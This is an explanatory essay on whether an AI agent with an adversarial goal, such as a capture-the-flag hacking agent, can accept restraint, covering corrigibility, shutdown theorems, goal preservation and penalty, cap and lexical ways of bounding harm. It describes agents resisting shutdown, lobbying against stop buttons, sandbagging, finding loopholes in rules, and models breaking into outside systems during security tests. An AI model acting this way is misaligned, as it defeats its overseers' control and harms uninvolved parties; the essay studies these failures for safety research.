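# Whether an agent built to defeat an opponent can accept restraint and keep its objective

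## What it means to restrain an objective without deleting it

An AI agent is a program that chooses and carries out actions toward a goal, and developers often give it the goal of beating an opponent. A chess engine, for example, has to checkmate the other player. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses capture-the-flag exercises, a kind of security test, to measure how well they can hack. It gives the model a fictional scenario and tells it that a secret called a "flag" is on another machine on the network. The model has to break in and retrieve the flag by whatever method it can find.

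The makers of an agent like this usually want it to hold back in some cases, for instance when the route to its target runs through a company that has nothing to do with the exercise, or when a supervisor calls a halt. In every other case they want it to keep trying to win, and to be good at it. One agent may not be able to do both, because a strong drive to win gives it a reason to get around its restraints, while a strong enough restraint may stop it from ever trying to win.

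### The objective and the opponent

An agent's objective is what its choices aim at. The objective is fixed if the agent neither revises it nor is uncertain about it. It is adversarial if the agent can achieve it only when an opponent loses.

Decision theorists write an objective down as a utility function, which assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. Because most actions have uncertain results, the agent also needs expected utility, which is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) gives the example of a lottery with a 50% chance of $100, a 30% chance of $300 and a 20% chance of $200. If utility is measured in dollars, the lottery's expected utility is 50 + 90 + 40 = 180. A maximiser always picks the action with the highest expected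 utility. For an agent that cares only about winning, a win can count as 1 and everything else as 0, so expected utility is the probability of winning.

Doubling every reward and penalty in the objective doesn't change the agent's choices, so a penalty for causing harm is large only relative to the reward for winning.

Philosophers disagree about whether a utility function describes something real in the agent, such as strength of desire, or merely summarises its preferences. If it is only a summary, an agent has an objective in the sense that its choices fit one, and the only way to find out whether it keeps that objective under a new restraint is to look at its choices.

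An adversarial objective suggests a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is exactly the other side's loss. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory, at first studied only games where, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* puts it, no player can gain except at another's expense. Chess is such a game, but a security test mostly is not, because the owner of the target wants to learn where the defences fail, and because an attack can hurt outsiders whose losses are not scored. Whether a game is zero-sum depends as much on what the players care about as on the rules. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* includes being the winner and feeling guilt, alongside prizes like money, among the consequences that a player may evaluate. Two chess players who each feel bad about crushing the other are therefore no longer playing a zero-sum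 game, even though the rules are the same.

### What "accept" can mean

A restraint is anything that stops the agent from taking an action its objective alone would favour. An agent might accept one by complying with it, not resisting it, or endorsing it.

An agent complies with a restraint if it does what the restraint requires when it applies, but the agent may still work to keep it from applying. In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Holtman (2019) simulated an agent that runs a car factory. The agent earns 2 points for each petrol car until the people around it press a button, after which it loses 2 points for each one. An electric car always earns 1 point. Once the button is pressed, the agent complies by switching to electric cars. Before then, it can give up a tenth of a time step's production to lobby for a later press, and Holtman found that it does so whenever lobbying has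 any effect. With enough lobbying power, it delays the press for all 25 time steps of the factory's life.

Researchers call an agent corrigible if it does not resist authorised attempts to stop, correct or change it. Not resisting includes leaving its shutdown button alone. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) introduced the notion in *Corrigibility* and asked for more. Their corrigible agent tolerates and preferably assists attempts to alter it or turn it off, does not manipulate or deceive its programmers, repairs broken safety measures or at least reports them, and preserves the programmers' control over any further agents it builds.

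*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a corrigible agent, which defers to legitimate principals, from a submissive one, which follows any instruction, even a malicious one. A corrigible agent can still disagree. Anthropic's constitution for Claude compares the disposition it describes to that of a conscientious objector. The model may object openly and decline to take part in a project it finds abhorrent, but it may not lie, commit sabotage or escape to keep its overseers from stopping it.

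Endorsing a restraint is stronger still, because the agent holds the restraint as its own and would keep it if given the choice. Anthropic hopes Claude will do this but does not want to depend on it, so it wants Claude to value this kind of safety for its own sake, whether or not Anthropic's reasons persuade Claude. Soares and colleagues had a related worry. They thought it unwise to build an agent that wants to resist but cannot, and wanted one with no incentive to resist. They argued that if a toaster design burns bread, the fix is not to add a refrigerating element to counteract the heating coil.

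It is unsettled whether anyone can build an agent that accepts restraint and keeps its adversarial objective. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) compares corrigibility to a constitutional limit, where the more powerful party accepts that others can narrow or revoke its mandate. The paper leaves open whether a system capable enough to resist can be corrigible. The minimum for an agent with an adversarial objective seems to be that it complies and does not resist. It would be better if the agent also endorsed the restraint, but that is much harder to confirm from outside.

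### What "deleted" can mean, and how to test for it

An objective can also disappear in more than one way.

- The goal is replaced. In the model that Soares and colleagues use, pressing the shutdown button swaps the agent's normal utility function, U_N, for another, U_S, that rewards only shutting down.
- The goal is rewritten. *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020) describes a safety layer that lets people improve an agent's utility function step by step, on the expectation that their first version will have flaws. "Get the flag" might become "get the flag, from the listed machine only".
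- The goal stays on paper but no longer changes what the agent does. This is deletion in effect.

Deletion in effect is the easiest of these to miss because the goal itself is unchanged. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) discusses an agent that tries to shut itself down as soon as it can, which is fairly safe but not very useful. Refusal can have the same result. Anthropic points out that Claude can always satisfy its hard constraints by refusing (these are the short list of things it must never do), but warns that too much refusal has serious downsides. An attack agent that turns down every exercise breaks no rule and still has its objective in its instructions, but it never pursues that objective.

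Rewriting raises a puzzle. A utility function can encode constraints along with goals, so adding a restraint often means editing the function. If the whole function counts as "the objective", then no agent can take on a restraint of this sort and keep its objective, simply by definition. That answer is correct and useless. A better question is what happens in the cases the restraint was never meant to cover: **where the restraint is not triggered, does the agent still rank its options as before and pursue them competently?**

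The test comes from the last of the five conditions that Soares and colleagues set for a corrigible agent with utility function U: "Otherwise, a U-agent should maximize U_N". *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) has a looser version, in which the agent should otherwise pursue its goals competently. More exactly, given any two options that do not trigger the restraint, the agent should prefer the first to the second if and only if the first has the higher expected utility according to U_N. It should then carry out its choice with its full ability. This second requirement is meant to catch an agent that picks the right plan but quietly executes it badly. In its constitution, Anthropic calls this sandbagging and tells Claude not to do it.

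Thorstad uses his dog to illustrate how a goal can survive a restraint. The dog picks up something disgusting on a walk and drops it when asked. He prefers eating it to not eating it, but if he is asked to drop it, he prefers to drop it. He can do this without losing his appetite, and he will presumably eat the next thing he finds if nobody objects.

A restraint can preserve an agent's objective completely and still be inadequate. Soares and colleagues proved that, until someone presses the shutdown button, one of their designs behaves exactly like an agent that has only U_N and believes no one will press the button. They rejected the design partly because such an agent would not give up even the smallest amount of U_N to make sure that the machines it builds also obey the button.

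That failure exposes a difficulty with the word "otherwise". The agent has to spend time and effort keeping a restraint in working order before anything triggers it. The restraint may fail if the agent neglects this work, but an agent that checks its off switch forever has given up its objective. Soares and colleagues noticed this tension but did not resolve it.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives an agent five aims in strict order: deferring to the human, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and, last, doing the task. The task still decides the agent's choice among options that do equally well on the first four aims. How much of the objective is left depends on how many such options there are, which varies with the setting.

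We should also expect a restrained agent to lose some performance. Researchers call the performance lost by adding a safety property a safety tax. When an attack agent gives up a win to spare a bystander, it accepts a loss its makers wanted it to accept. If it also starts losing exercises where no bystander was at risk, the restraint is beginning, in effect, to delete its objective, and this can happen gradually.

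### Which restraints are at issue

The purest form of a moral limit on means is the side constraint, a rule that excludes a kind of action however much it would serve the objective. Anthropic's hard constraints work this way. They limit what Claude may do without giving it further goals to promote. For example, Claude must never assist a bioweapons attack, but the constraint does not direct it to prevent attacks by others.

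Concern for others is a response to what happens to them, and it comes in degrees. Developers can express it by subtracting a penalty from the agent's score when it harms someone, though a large enough gain can outweigh the penalty. Concern for bystanders does not change the contest itself, but concern for the opponent seems to conflict directly with the objective, since the opponent has to lose.

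Wanting to win is different from wanting the opponent to suffer, so restraint conflicts with the objective less than it seems to. Even in a zero-sum game, where raising one's own score lowers the opponent's by the same amount, the score doesn't count harm done to the opponent outside the game. Suppose an agent could choose between two equally certain wins, one of which would also ruin the loser's computer. An agent that only wants to win would be indifferent between them, so it could learn to spare the computer without giving up any wins. A spiteful agent would have to give up part of what it wants, because it would prefer the win that ruins the computer.

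The remaining kind of restraint is second thoughts, in which the agent stops partway, asks before acting, or is overruled. A supervisor's message or the agent's own doubt may trigger them. This kind includes deference, where the agent leaves a decision to a human it could have bypassed. Second thoughts can also conflict with moral limits, since a submissive agent would drop all of its limits as soon as somebody told it to.

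### A running example

This case and its numbers are invented. A company hires a security firm to test its defences, and the firm uses an AI agent whose objective is to capture a flag on the company's server. The company has authorised attacks on that server only. The agent's scope is the set of targets and methods the company has authorised. The agent has three routes to the flag.

| Route | What the agent does | Chance of winning | Chance of harming an outsider |
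|---|---|---|---|
| A | Attacks the authorised server directly | 60% | 0.1% |
| B | Breaks in through a supplier that has no part in the test | 90% | 100% |
| C | Stands down | 0% | 0% |

The supplier never agreed to anything. Route A is not perfectly safe either, since few real actions are, and a restraint has to treat that 0.1% risk somehow.

### Four kinds of evidence

Decision theory and game theory can show what follows for every agent that meets certain assumptions, so they can rule out a design before anyone builds it. Their weakness is that real systems may not meet those assumptions. Thorstad, for example, rejects one theorem about shutdown because it assumes that training places no constraint on how an agent behaves in new situations.

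Simulated game agents are the clearest cases for the test for deletion in effect, because the researchers wrote the objective and can count wins and harms with the restraint on and off. But the simulated worlds are small, and an agent that collects coins on a grid has few ways to get around a rule.

Controlled experiments with language models use systems much closer to those that companies deploy, and experimenters can change one instruction at a time to see its effect. The objective is less certain in these experiments because it comes partly from the prompt and partly from training that outsiders cannot inspect. The results may also depend on a single set-up. Thorstad makes this criticism of a prominent shutdown experiment, which tested thirteen models on only one task, with no significant harm at stake.

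Incidents involve real targets and real damage, which no experiment can ethically arrange, but they are few and nobody planned them as a comparison. Anthropic's assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into outside systems during security exercises is based on seven runs. The company found no sign of goals beyond the assigned task, so the cases are directly relevant to agents with a fixed objective. The models' beliefs are harder to establish. Anthropic at first accepted their stated belief that they were inside a simulation, but later wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based on what Claude said. It then rebuilt one incident as a test for newer models. It is cautious about those results too, because the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly this time, that the environment was simulated.

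## Theory: why a goal-maximiser would resist restraint

To resist restraint, an agent needs only a goal and enough understanding to see that the restraint gets in the way. It does not need a wish for freedom or a fear of death. *The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argued that almost all advanced AI systems would protect their goals from modification and themselves from harm. The paper opened with a chess-playing robot, which Omohundro thought would be dangerous unless its designers took special care. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) condensed the argument: a robot that aims to play good chess will play none if someone turns it off, so it should try to stay on.

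### Judging a change by the present goal

The same reasoning applies when people want to change the agent's goal and leave it running. Suppose an agent maximises a utility function U, and its programmers want to replace U with V.

1. The agent compares a future in which it keeps U with a future in which it has V.
2. With U it will go on working towards U, and with V it will work towards V.
3. In most cases, the future with V therefore contains less of what U rewards.
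4. The agent is still choosing by U when it makes this comparison, so it prefers the future in which nothing changes.
5. If it has a cheap way to stop the programmers, using it has the higher expected utility.

The attack agent in the running example has a 60% chance of capturing the flag by the authorised route. The security firm now wants it to drop that goal and write up the weaknesses it has found so far. Under the agent's present goal, keeping the goal is worth 0.6 and accepting the new one is worth nothing. The agent would value writing reports after the change, but it decides whether to accept the change using its present goal.

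Soares and colleagues add that telling the agent about the mistake does not help. An agent that learns its programmers meant to give it V still chooses by U, and U assigns no value to doing what the programmers meant. The agent may even have a reason to hide the error from them.

The argument has exceptions, and Omohundro discussed some systems that would want to modify their own goals. For example, an agent facing blackmail might be better off if it actually stopped caring about what the blackmailer threatens.

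Resistance also requires a certain level of ability. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) gives the example of MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, which people can shut down whenever they like because it does not know that they can and has no means of preventing it. So an agent with a strong drive to win will resist only if it also knows about the off switch and can affect it. An agent that breaks into computers is much closer to meeting those conditions than one that only moves pieces on a board.

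### Why an opponent makes it worse

Limits make it harder for most agents to reach their goals, and in a contest they also help the opponent. In game theory, the value of a zero-sum game to a player is the highest average payoff that player can guarantee. Taking options away from a player can never raise this value, because the player could already have left those options unused. The opponent gains any value the player loses.

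Rock-paper-scissors shows how much losing an option can hurt an agent. If a win scores 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0, an agent with all three moves can guarantee an average score of 0, but no better. If the agent can't play rock and its opponent knows this, its best strategy is to play paper a third of the time and scissors two thirds of the time. Against a good opponent, it then loses a third of a point per round on average.

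An agent that cares only about winning a zero-sum contest never gains from a limit on its own moves. Some limits make no difference, such as a ban on chess moves that lose anyway. Outside zero-sum games a limit can help, as when a negotiator who has no authority to pay more gets a better price. But in a zero-sum contest, the opponent has a reason to look for the limit and exploit it. If a company knew that an agent attacking it would never touch a supplier's machines, it could keep its secrets there.

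### Thornley's shutdown theorem

Omohundro's argument is informal, and Thornley set out to find exactly which assumptions produce resistance. He imagines an agent with a shutdown button and three actions. It can leave the button alone (Leave), try to prevent anyone from pressing it (Prevent), or try to press it (Cause). These actions change the probability that the button ends up pressed, but not how well things go afterwards if it is pressed or if it isn't.

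Suppose that the attack agent captures the flag 60% of the time if it keeps running and never if it is shut down. With some invented probabilities for the button, its choice looks like this:

| Action | Chance of shutdown | Chance of capturing the flag |
|---|---|---|
| Leave | 50% | 30% |
| Prevent | 10% | 54% |
| Press | 90% | 6% |

The theorem covers any agent that meets six conditions. In plain words:

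- Its preference between two prospects does not depend on what else is on offer.
- It thinks at least one step ahead, and values an action by what it expects to do or get afterwards.
- It does not care in itself whether it has tampered with the button, only about what else happens.
- If it likes two prospects equally, shifting probability from one to the other makes no difference to it.
- If it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
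- If it prefers X to Y, it prefers a higher chance of X and a correspondingly lower chance of Y.

Thornley proves that an agent of this kind will reliably choose Prevent if it prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed, and Press if it prefers what it expects after a press. The proof first shows that the agent is indifferent to tampering itself. The three actions then differ only in how likely they make each outcome, so the agent picks the one that makes its preferred outcome most likely.

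A game-playing agent could have reason either to resist shutdown or to seek it. If an interrupted chess game counts as a draw, an engine that is winning should try to stop anyone from pressing its off button, and an engine that is losing should try to get itself shut down.

Another of Thornley's theorems links an agent's patience, meaning its willingness to give up something now for more later, to its willingness to give something up to prevent a shutdown. His example is an agent that discovers facts. If it is patient enough to prefer 101 facts tomorrow to 50 today, it will also give up the 50 to prevent a shutdown that would keep it from discovering the 101. In the table above, if guarding the button took so much time that the chance of capture without a shutdown fell from 60% to 50%, Prevent would still give a 45% chance of capture overall, against 30% for Leave. An agent with no patience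 would not make this trade, but it would be of little use for anything that takes planning.

Thornley's argument depends most on the condition that the agent is indifferent to tampering. He checks whether a useful agent could safely break any of the other conditions, and finds little hope in most of them. An agent that does not think one step ahead, or does not prefer better chances of getting what it wants, would hardly be competent. But an agent that dislikes tampering could, it seems, still be good at almost any job.

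For an agent that cares only about winning, though, indifference to tampering is hardly an extra assumption. Two histories that end in the same win are equally good by its objective, even if the agent disabled its off switch in one of them. The theorem therefore applies to such an agent almost by definition, and a designer who wants to avoid its conclusion has to give the agent something else to care about.

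### The nearest unblocked strategy

A restraint can also fail while the agent obeys it to the letter. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes how, when designers forbid or penalise one harmful way of reaching a goal, the agent may choose the most similar action that the rule does not cover. In its main example, programmers penalise an AI for giving people heroin to make them happy, so the AI turns to cocaine. When they penalise more drugs, it plans to research a new one. When they forbid it to administer any drugs, it considers paying humans to do it.

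*Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* points out that the banned behaviour probably scored highly on the agent's own measure, since the agent chose it while trying to maximise that measure. Similar behaviours will often score highly for the same reason, so the problem is more than bad luck in the choice of rule.

In the running example, the agent at first prefers breaking in through the supplier, which has a 90% chance of success, to the authorised route, which has a 60% chance. If the firm forbids attacks on the supplier's machines, the agent might find a supplier employee's password on the company's server and log in with it, which is arguably not an attack and has an 85% chance. If the firm also forbids stolen passwords, the agent might slip malicious code into a software package that the supplier installs automatically, for a 75% chance. It chooses the authorised route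 only when the rules cover every harmful option with a better than 60% chance. Improving the authorised route therefore makes the rules easier to get right, because fewer harmful options will then have a better chance of success.

Eurisko, a program built by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat, did something similar in a naval wargame tournament in the early 1980s. The rules made each fleet hold some tonnage back as fuel tenders. Eurisko used warships for this, so that damaged ships could swap places with fresh ones. The organisers changed the rules to slow swapping, but by Lenat's account the new rules opened more loopholes than they closed. In one, a damaged ship sank itself so that it would not slow the fleet down. The organisers were changing a game for all its players, not correcting an agent's goal, but the search for wins adapted to the new wording in the same way.

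Arbital gives three preconditions for the problem: the agent chooses actions for their consequences (or runs a similar search), the setting is too rich for anyone to list all the relevant options, and the designers cannot state exactly what they value. In noughts and crosses, a designer who forbids the centre square can check the whole board and confirm that no other square serves the same purpose. Chess is far too large for that, but its rules define checkmate exactly, so designers don't have to keep patching the definition of winning. Hacking is a rich setting in which success is easy to define but acceptable means are not, so an agent can have a precise goal and only vague limits on how it pursues it.

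Soares and colleagues think that if designers penalise deception, an agent with a reason to deceive will search for unusual ways to influence people's beliefs that fall outside their definition of it. They would consider code that runs such a search dangerous even if they expected the search to find nothing.

One commenter on Arbital's article replied that sensible people are unlikely to build a system that maximises something subject to an improvised list of exceptions, because the approach looks doomed. That may be true of an AI meant to promote human happiness, but it is less reassuring about attack agents, because "capture the flag, but don't do any of the following" is a natural way to write the instructions for a security test.

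### Thorstad's replies

Thorstad thinks these arguments need much stronger premises than their supporters have defended. He disputes the specific claim that it is hard to build a competent agent that would shut down on request when its actions would otherwise lead to an existential catastrophe. He does not expect critics of that claim to deny that some systems resist shutdown in some situations. Breaking into a supplier is far less serious than an existential catastrophe, so his argument has to be tested again for an agent with a narrow adversarial objective.

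The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalised Omohundro's argument in 2012. He claimed that some intermediate aims, such as self-preservation, raise an agent's chances of success for a wide range of final goals and situations. It seems to follow that agents with those goals will tend to preserve themselves, and so avoid shutdown. Thorstad objects that an agent may have several goals. Avoiding shutdown may serve one of them and conflict with another, such as respect for what people want. To predict what the agent does, we would need to know all of its goals and how much weight it gives each one.

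This is a good objection to a claim about AI agents in general, but it does not apply to an agent whose only objective is winning, because that agent has nothing to weigh against staying on. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) makes a criticism with the same limit. It argues that formal results by Alexander Turner and colleagues about what most possible goals would favour reveal little about how one particular agent will behave. When we know that the agent's objective is winning, we can work out directly what winning requires instead of reasoning from most possible goals.

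Thorstad also replies that a request to shut down is evidence, because the people making it have probably noticed something wrong. The agent should therefore think it more likely that carrying on will end badly, and if the possible harm is great enough, it may prefer to be off. He shows that this can happen even if the agent has no dislike of tampering, so it is compatible with all six of Thornley's conditions.

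The pure win-seeker can draw the same inference, and may even become quite sure that continuing will hurt somebody, but its expected utility changes only with evidence about its chances of winning, such as a sign that the flag is a decoy. A defender who is about to lose also has a strong reason to fake a message from the supervisor, so an attack agent might reasonably take a sudden request to stop as a sign that its attack is working.

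Thorstad's remaining reply is that preferences can be conditional, as his dog's are when it is asked to drop something. An agent that respects human wishes would see a difference between tampering with a button unprompted and tampering after someone has asked it to shut down. It would therefore not be indifferent to tampering in the way Thornley's theorem requires.

Whether this reply works depends on what "single and fixed" means. An agent whose only objective is to win has no such conditional preference. But a single, fixed objective can also be conditional. The objective "win, unless a supervisor tells you to stop" never changes, leaves the agent with no uncertainty about its goal, and requires no general concern for human wishes. So the reply partly holds, provided that someone writes the condition into the objective.

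In Thorstad's model, the human decides whether to make the request before the agent acts. But an agent that acts earlier could try to prevent the request, as Holtman's simulated car factory did when it lobbied to delay its stop button. Some researchers have proposed designs to remove that incentive, and Thorstad argues that at least one of them reduces performance too much.

Thorstad admits that a supporter of the shutdown arguments could answer him by assuming that agents will care little about morality or human preferences, but he objects that nobody has properly defended this assumption. He seems right to ask for a defence in the case of a language model trained on human writing and then trained to be helpful. But an agent trained only on wins and losses fits the assumption by design.

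### Motives that are not about outcomes

All of these arguments assume an agent that ranks actions by their consequences. Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, argues that safety should rest mainly on a different sort of motive, one that applies to the action itself. An agent with such a motive against lying rejects any action that involves a lie. It would refuse to lie today even if refusing meant that it told five lies later, because it is not trying to reduce the number of lies told, whether by itself or by others.

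A motive like this blocks harmful means directly. The attack agent would rule out breaking into the supplier before comparing its options, so it would not have to work out whether the break-in served its objective. Carlsmith compares such constraints to filters, as when an honest person makes sure that what they say is honest enough and then chooses on other grounds, rather than looking for the most honest thing to say. A motive against tampering with the off switch breaks the condition on which Thornley's theorem depends.

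Thornley considered this solution and doubts that anyone could rely on it, partly because the aversion might be too weak. In the table above, Prevent beats Leave by 24 percentage points, so an aversion worth 30 points would keep the agent away from the button, but not if tampering raised the chance of winning by 50 points. Carlsmith agrees that the weight is hard to set, because too strong an aversion may make the agent so cautious about breaking the rule that it is no longer useful.

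Thornley also worries that the motive might not generalise. Suppose trainers penalise an agent whenever it physically blocks a person from reaching the button, until it stops. It may have learned not to interfere with human control, or it may have learned only not to stand in the way. If so, it could still mislead the person, build a decoy button or get another agent to do the blocking. Thornley thinks nobody understands these systems well enough to tell which lesson they learned.

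Carlsmith is more hopeful. Image classifiers recognise cats in photographs unlike those they trained on, even though they probably do not represent cats as people do, and he suspects that recognising forbidden actions is a similar task. An AI's motive for avoiding those actions does not have to match the human concept perfectly, as long as the two agree in the dangerous cases that come up. He still thinks it would be extremely dangerous to rely on this with AIs smarter than humans. He is particularly concerned about whether restraint will carry over from situations where misbehaviour could not succeed to situations where it could, since testing mostly covers the former.

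Thorstad is also hopeful, and disputes an argument for pessimism by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar. They assume that the agent is equally likely to have learned any reward function that fits the training data. For any such function that favours shutting down in a new situation, one can build another that favours staying on, by swapping the reward for being off with the reward for a state the agent can keep returning to. With enough such states, shutting down becomes very unlikely. Thorstad answers that learning does not work like this. Someone who has learned not to steal will walk past an unattended albino snake, even if they have never seen one, and adding more ways to misbehave with the snake hardly makes misbehaviour more likely.

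Much of this disagreement depends on whether training teaches an agent a general idea or a list of cases, which experiments can investigate. An adversarial objective probably makes the general idea harder to teach. Practice against an opponent rewards an agent for finding moves its opponent didn't foresee, and the same skill helps it find what a rule's author didn't foresee.

### A limit that was there from the start

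The goal-preservation argument is about changes to a goal, so it gives no reason to expect resistance to a limit that was part of the goal all along. Suppose that the attack agent's utility function, from its first day, gives 1 for a flag captured through the authorised server and 0 for anything else. The authorised route is now worth 0.6 and the supplier route is worth nothing. If somebody offers to remove the limit, the agent can predict that it would then go through the supplier and capture the flag 90% of the time. By its present goal those captures are worth nothing, so it has a reason to turn the offer down. **The reasoning that makes an agent resist a new limit makes it protect an old one.**

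However, the limit has to be among the criteria the agent uses to choose its actions, not just a sentence in its instructions. If training gave the agent only a desire to win, a rule in the prompt is one more obstacle to winning, even if the rule was there from the start.

An agent that protects its limits will also protect the mistakes in them. If the firm listed the wrong server, the agent has the same reason to resist a correction as to resist the removal of its limits. A motive about the agent's own actions need not cause this resistance. Carlsmith's honest agent refuses to lie now but does not try to prevent its own future lies, so its honesty gives it no reason to resist a change that would make it dishonest later. This makes the agent easier to change, whether its makers are correcting it or someone else is corrupting it.

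Limiting the agent's means does not make it willing to stop, either. An agent that will only ever attack the authorised server still has a 60% chance of winning if it keeps running and no chance if it is shut down. Unless its limits also cover the button, the numbers in the table above stay the same and Prevent is still its best move.

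## Theory: ways to bound a fixed objective

A designer who wants the attack agent to leave the supplier alone can limit the agent's choices in several ways, which lead to different results. In the running example, the agent has three routes. Route A, the authorised attack, wins 60% of the time with a 0.1% risk to outsiders. Route B wins 90% of the time but always harms the supplier. Route C is standing down. Let w be the chance of winning and h the expected harm, with one harmed outsider as one unit. An agent with no bound picks the route with the highest w, which is B.

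### Putting a price on harm

The simplest bound is a penalty. The agent maximises w − λh, where λ (lambda) is the price of one unit of harm and a win is worth 1. The routes then score:

- Route A: 0.6 − 0.001λ
- Route B: 0.9 − λ
- Route C: 0

Route A beats B when λ is above 0.3 ÷ 0.999, or about 0.3, and beats C when λ is below 0.6 ÷ 0.001, or 600. If λ is below about 0.3, the agent breaks into the supplier, and if λ is above 600, it stands down.

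The top of the window is about 2,000 times the bottom, which should make a suitable λ easy to choose, but the window is that wide only because route A is so safe. If route A harmed an outsider 5% of the time, λ would have to lie between about 0.32 and 12. If it did so two times in three, the window would close, and no penalty would make the agent choose route A.

A good defence can also push the agent towards the supplier. Suppose λ is 0.5, so that route A scores almost 0.6 and route B scores 0.4. The company then hardens its server until route A works only 5% of the time. A now scores about 0.05 and B still scores 0.4, so the agent switches to the supplier. Setting λ above 0.9 would prevent this, because route B would then score worse than standing down, however rarely route A worked.

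The penalty also has to increase with the reward for a win. Suppose a designer sets λ at 10, and a colleague later raises the reward for a win from 1 to 100 to make the agent try harder. Route B now scores 90 − 10 = 80 and route A scores just under 60, so the agent goes through the supplier even though the penalty hasn't changed.

### Rationing harm

A designer can also cap harm instead of penalising it. The agent then maximises its chance of winning while keeping its expected harm at or below a limit. The usual framework is the constrained Markov decision process. A Markov decision process models an agent moving through states, where what happens next depends only on the current state and the agent's action. The constrained version also assigns an amount of harm to each action and limits the expected total, as calculated at the start. Eitan Altman's 1999 book is the standard reference. Its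 publisher, Routledge, gives the example of a controller that has to keep delays low and throughput high.

Suppose expected harm is capped at 0.1. Always taking route B would exceed the cap, but the agent can choose at random. If it takes B with probability x and A otherwise, its expected harm is x + 0.001(1 − x), which reaches 0.1 when x is about 0.099. So the agent breaks into the supplier about 10% of the time and wins about 63% of its tests.

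Caps often produce random choices like this. *Safe Posterior Sampling for Constrained MDPs with Bounded Constraint Violation* (2023) notes that an optimal policy for a constrained problem may need to randomise. *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* shows that an agent with K caps never has to randomise in more than K states when the reward and the costs are long-run averages.

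The cap also implies a value for λ in the penalty formula. An agent is willing to mix A and B only if it is indifferent between them, which happens when λ is about 0.3, the bottom of the window. Mathematicians call this implied value a Lagrange multiplier.

The agent will use all that a cap of this kind allows, so a limit of 0.1, which may sound low, means about ten break-ins in every hundred tests. With a cap of 0.001, the agent would take route A every time. With a cap of 0.0005, it would take route A half the time, stand down the other half, and win 30% of its tests.

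Averages can also hide how bad the worst cases are. A 10% chance of harming one company and a 0.01% chance of harming a thousand both have an expected harm of 0.1. *Tilted Quantile Gradient Updates for Quantile-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compared an agent trained to keep its average cost under a limit of 15 with agents trained to stay under that limit in most episodes. The first agent's 90th-percentile cost was well above 15.

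Gan and Mandal (2026), in *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, point out that the standard cap applies only at the start, so histories with little harm can offset histories with a lot. Suppose the attack agent decides at random on Monday whether to break into the supplier, with a 10% chance that it will, and spends the week carrying out that decision. In one week out of ten, it is on its way in by Tuesday and harm is certain, yet it has kept to Monday's cap. Gan and Mandal require the expected harm still to come to stay within a bound after every history the agent could reach. The agent would then have to turn back on Tuesday, or at least make a break-in unlikely from there. But their bound still applies to an expectation, so an agent could delay its random choice until the moment of the break-in and keep its 10% chance.

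Their stricter rule requires the agent to remember how it reached its present state. In their example, a process starts in one of two states with equal probability, then always moves to the same third state, where a costly action earns a reward. The bound allows that cost from only one of the starting states. An agent that remembers where it started can therefore take the action half the time, while one that looks only at its present state can never take it. Gan and Mandal also prove that finding even a nearly optimal policy for an agent without memory is NP-hard, which means that no efficient method is known and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. They give an efficient method for agents with memory.

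### Ruling acts out

A side constraint removes options before the agent compares them. Suppose the rule excludes any act with more than a 1% chance of harming an outsider. This excludes route B, so the agent chooses between A and C. It takes A, the better of the two, and wins 60% of the time. Any threshold from 0.1% up to just under 100% gives the same result.

Raising the value of a win to a million would not change this choice, because route B is no longer in the comparison. Earlier good behaviour doesn't permit the agent to break in either. These are advantages over a penalty and a cap.

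The rule still needs a number, though. If it excluded every act with any chance of harm at all, only standing down would remain.

The designer also has to decide what counts as one act. A hundred steps, each with a 0.9% chance of harm, would each pass a 1% rule, but together they have about a 60% chance of harming someone. Applying the rule to whole plans avoids this, but a plan to use route A in twenty tests would then break the rule, because it has about a 2% chance of harm, even though each test would be allowed on its own. And if a constraint names forbidden acts rather than levels of risk, the agent may switch to the most similar act that isn't forbidden, known as the nearest unblocked strategy.

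### Putting harm first

Lexical priority ranks the aims. The agent first minimises expected harm, and considers its chance of winning only to break ties. In the example, route C has zero expected harm and route A has 0.001. Even that small difference makes the agent stand down every time, which has the same effect as deleting its objective.

With some tolerance on the first aim, the agent can choose route A again. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) describes agents that shortlist the actions scoring within τ (tau) of the best on the first aim, then choose among those by the second. With τ at 0.01, the agent keeps C and A, drops B, and takes A because A is more likely to win.

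In this example, the tolerance works just like the 1% side constraint, except that a lexical rule measures harm from the safest available option rather than from zero. If the safest option carried a 3% risk, the side constraint would forbid every option, while the lexical rule would allow risks of up to 4%. Skalse and colleagues count it as an advantage that the designer doesn't need to know in advance how safe the agent can be. This advantage is small for a tester that can nearly always stand down.

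Their main proof shows that their agents learn the correct lexical choice if τ is smaller than the smallest gap between the values of any two actions. In the running example, that gap is the 0.001 between the harm of A and the harm of C. With a tolerance below 0.001, the agent learns to stand down, which is the correct lexical choice. The theorem doesn't cover the tolerance of 0.01 that gives a sensible answer, although a weaker result still limits how much extra harm the agent can end up causing.

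The proof also assumes that the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often while it learns. Skalse and colleagues guarantee safety only for the final policy. An attack agent that learned this way on real networks would break into many suppliers before reaching that policy.

In *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, Tercan and Prabhu (2024) report that earlier lexical methods also had practical problems, such as agents never reaching their goal.

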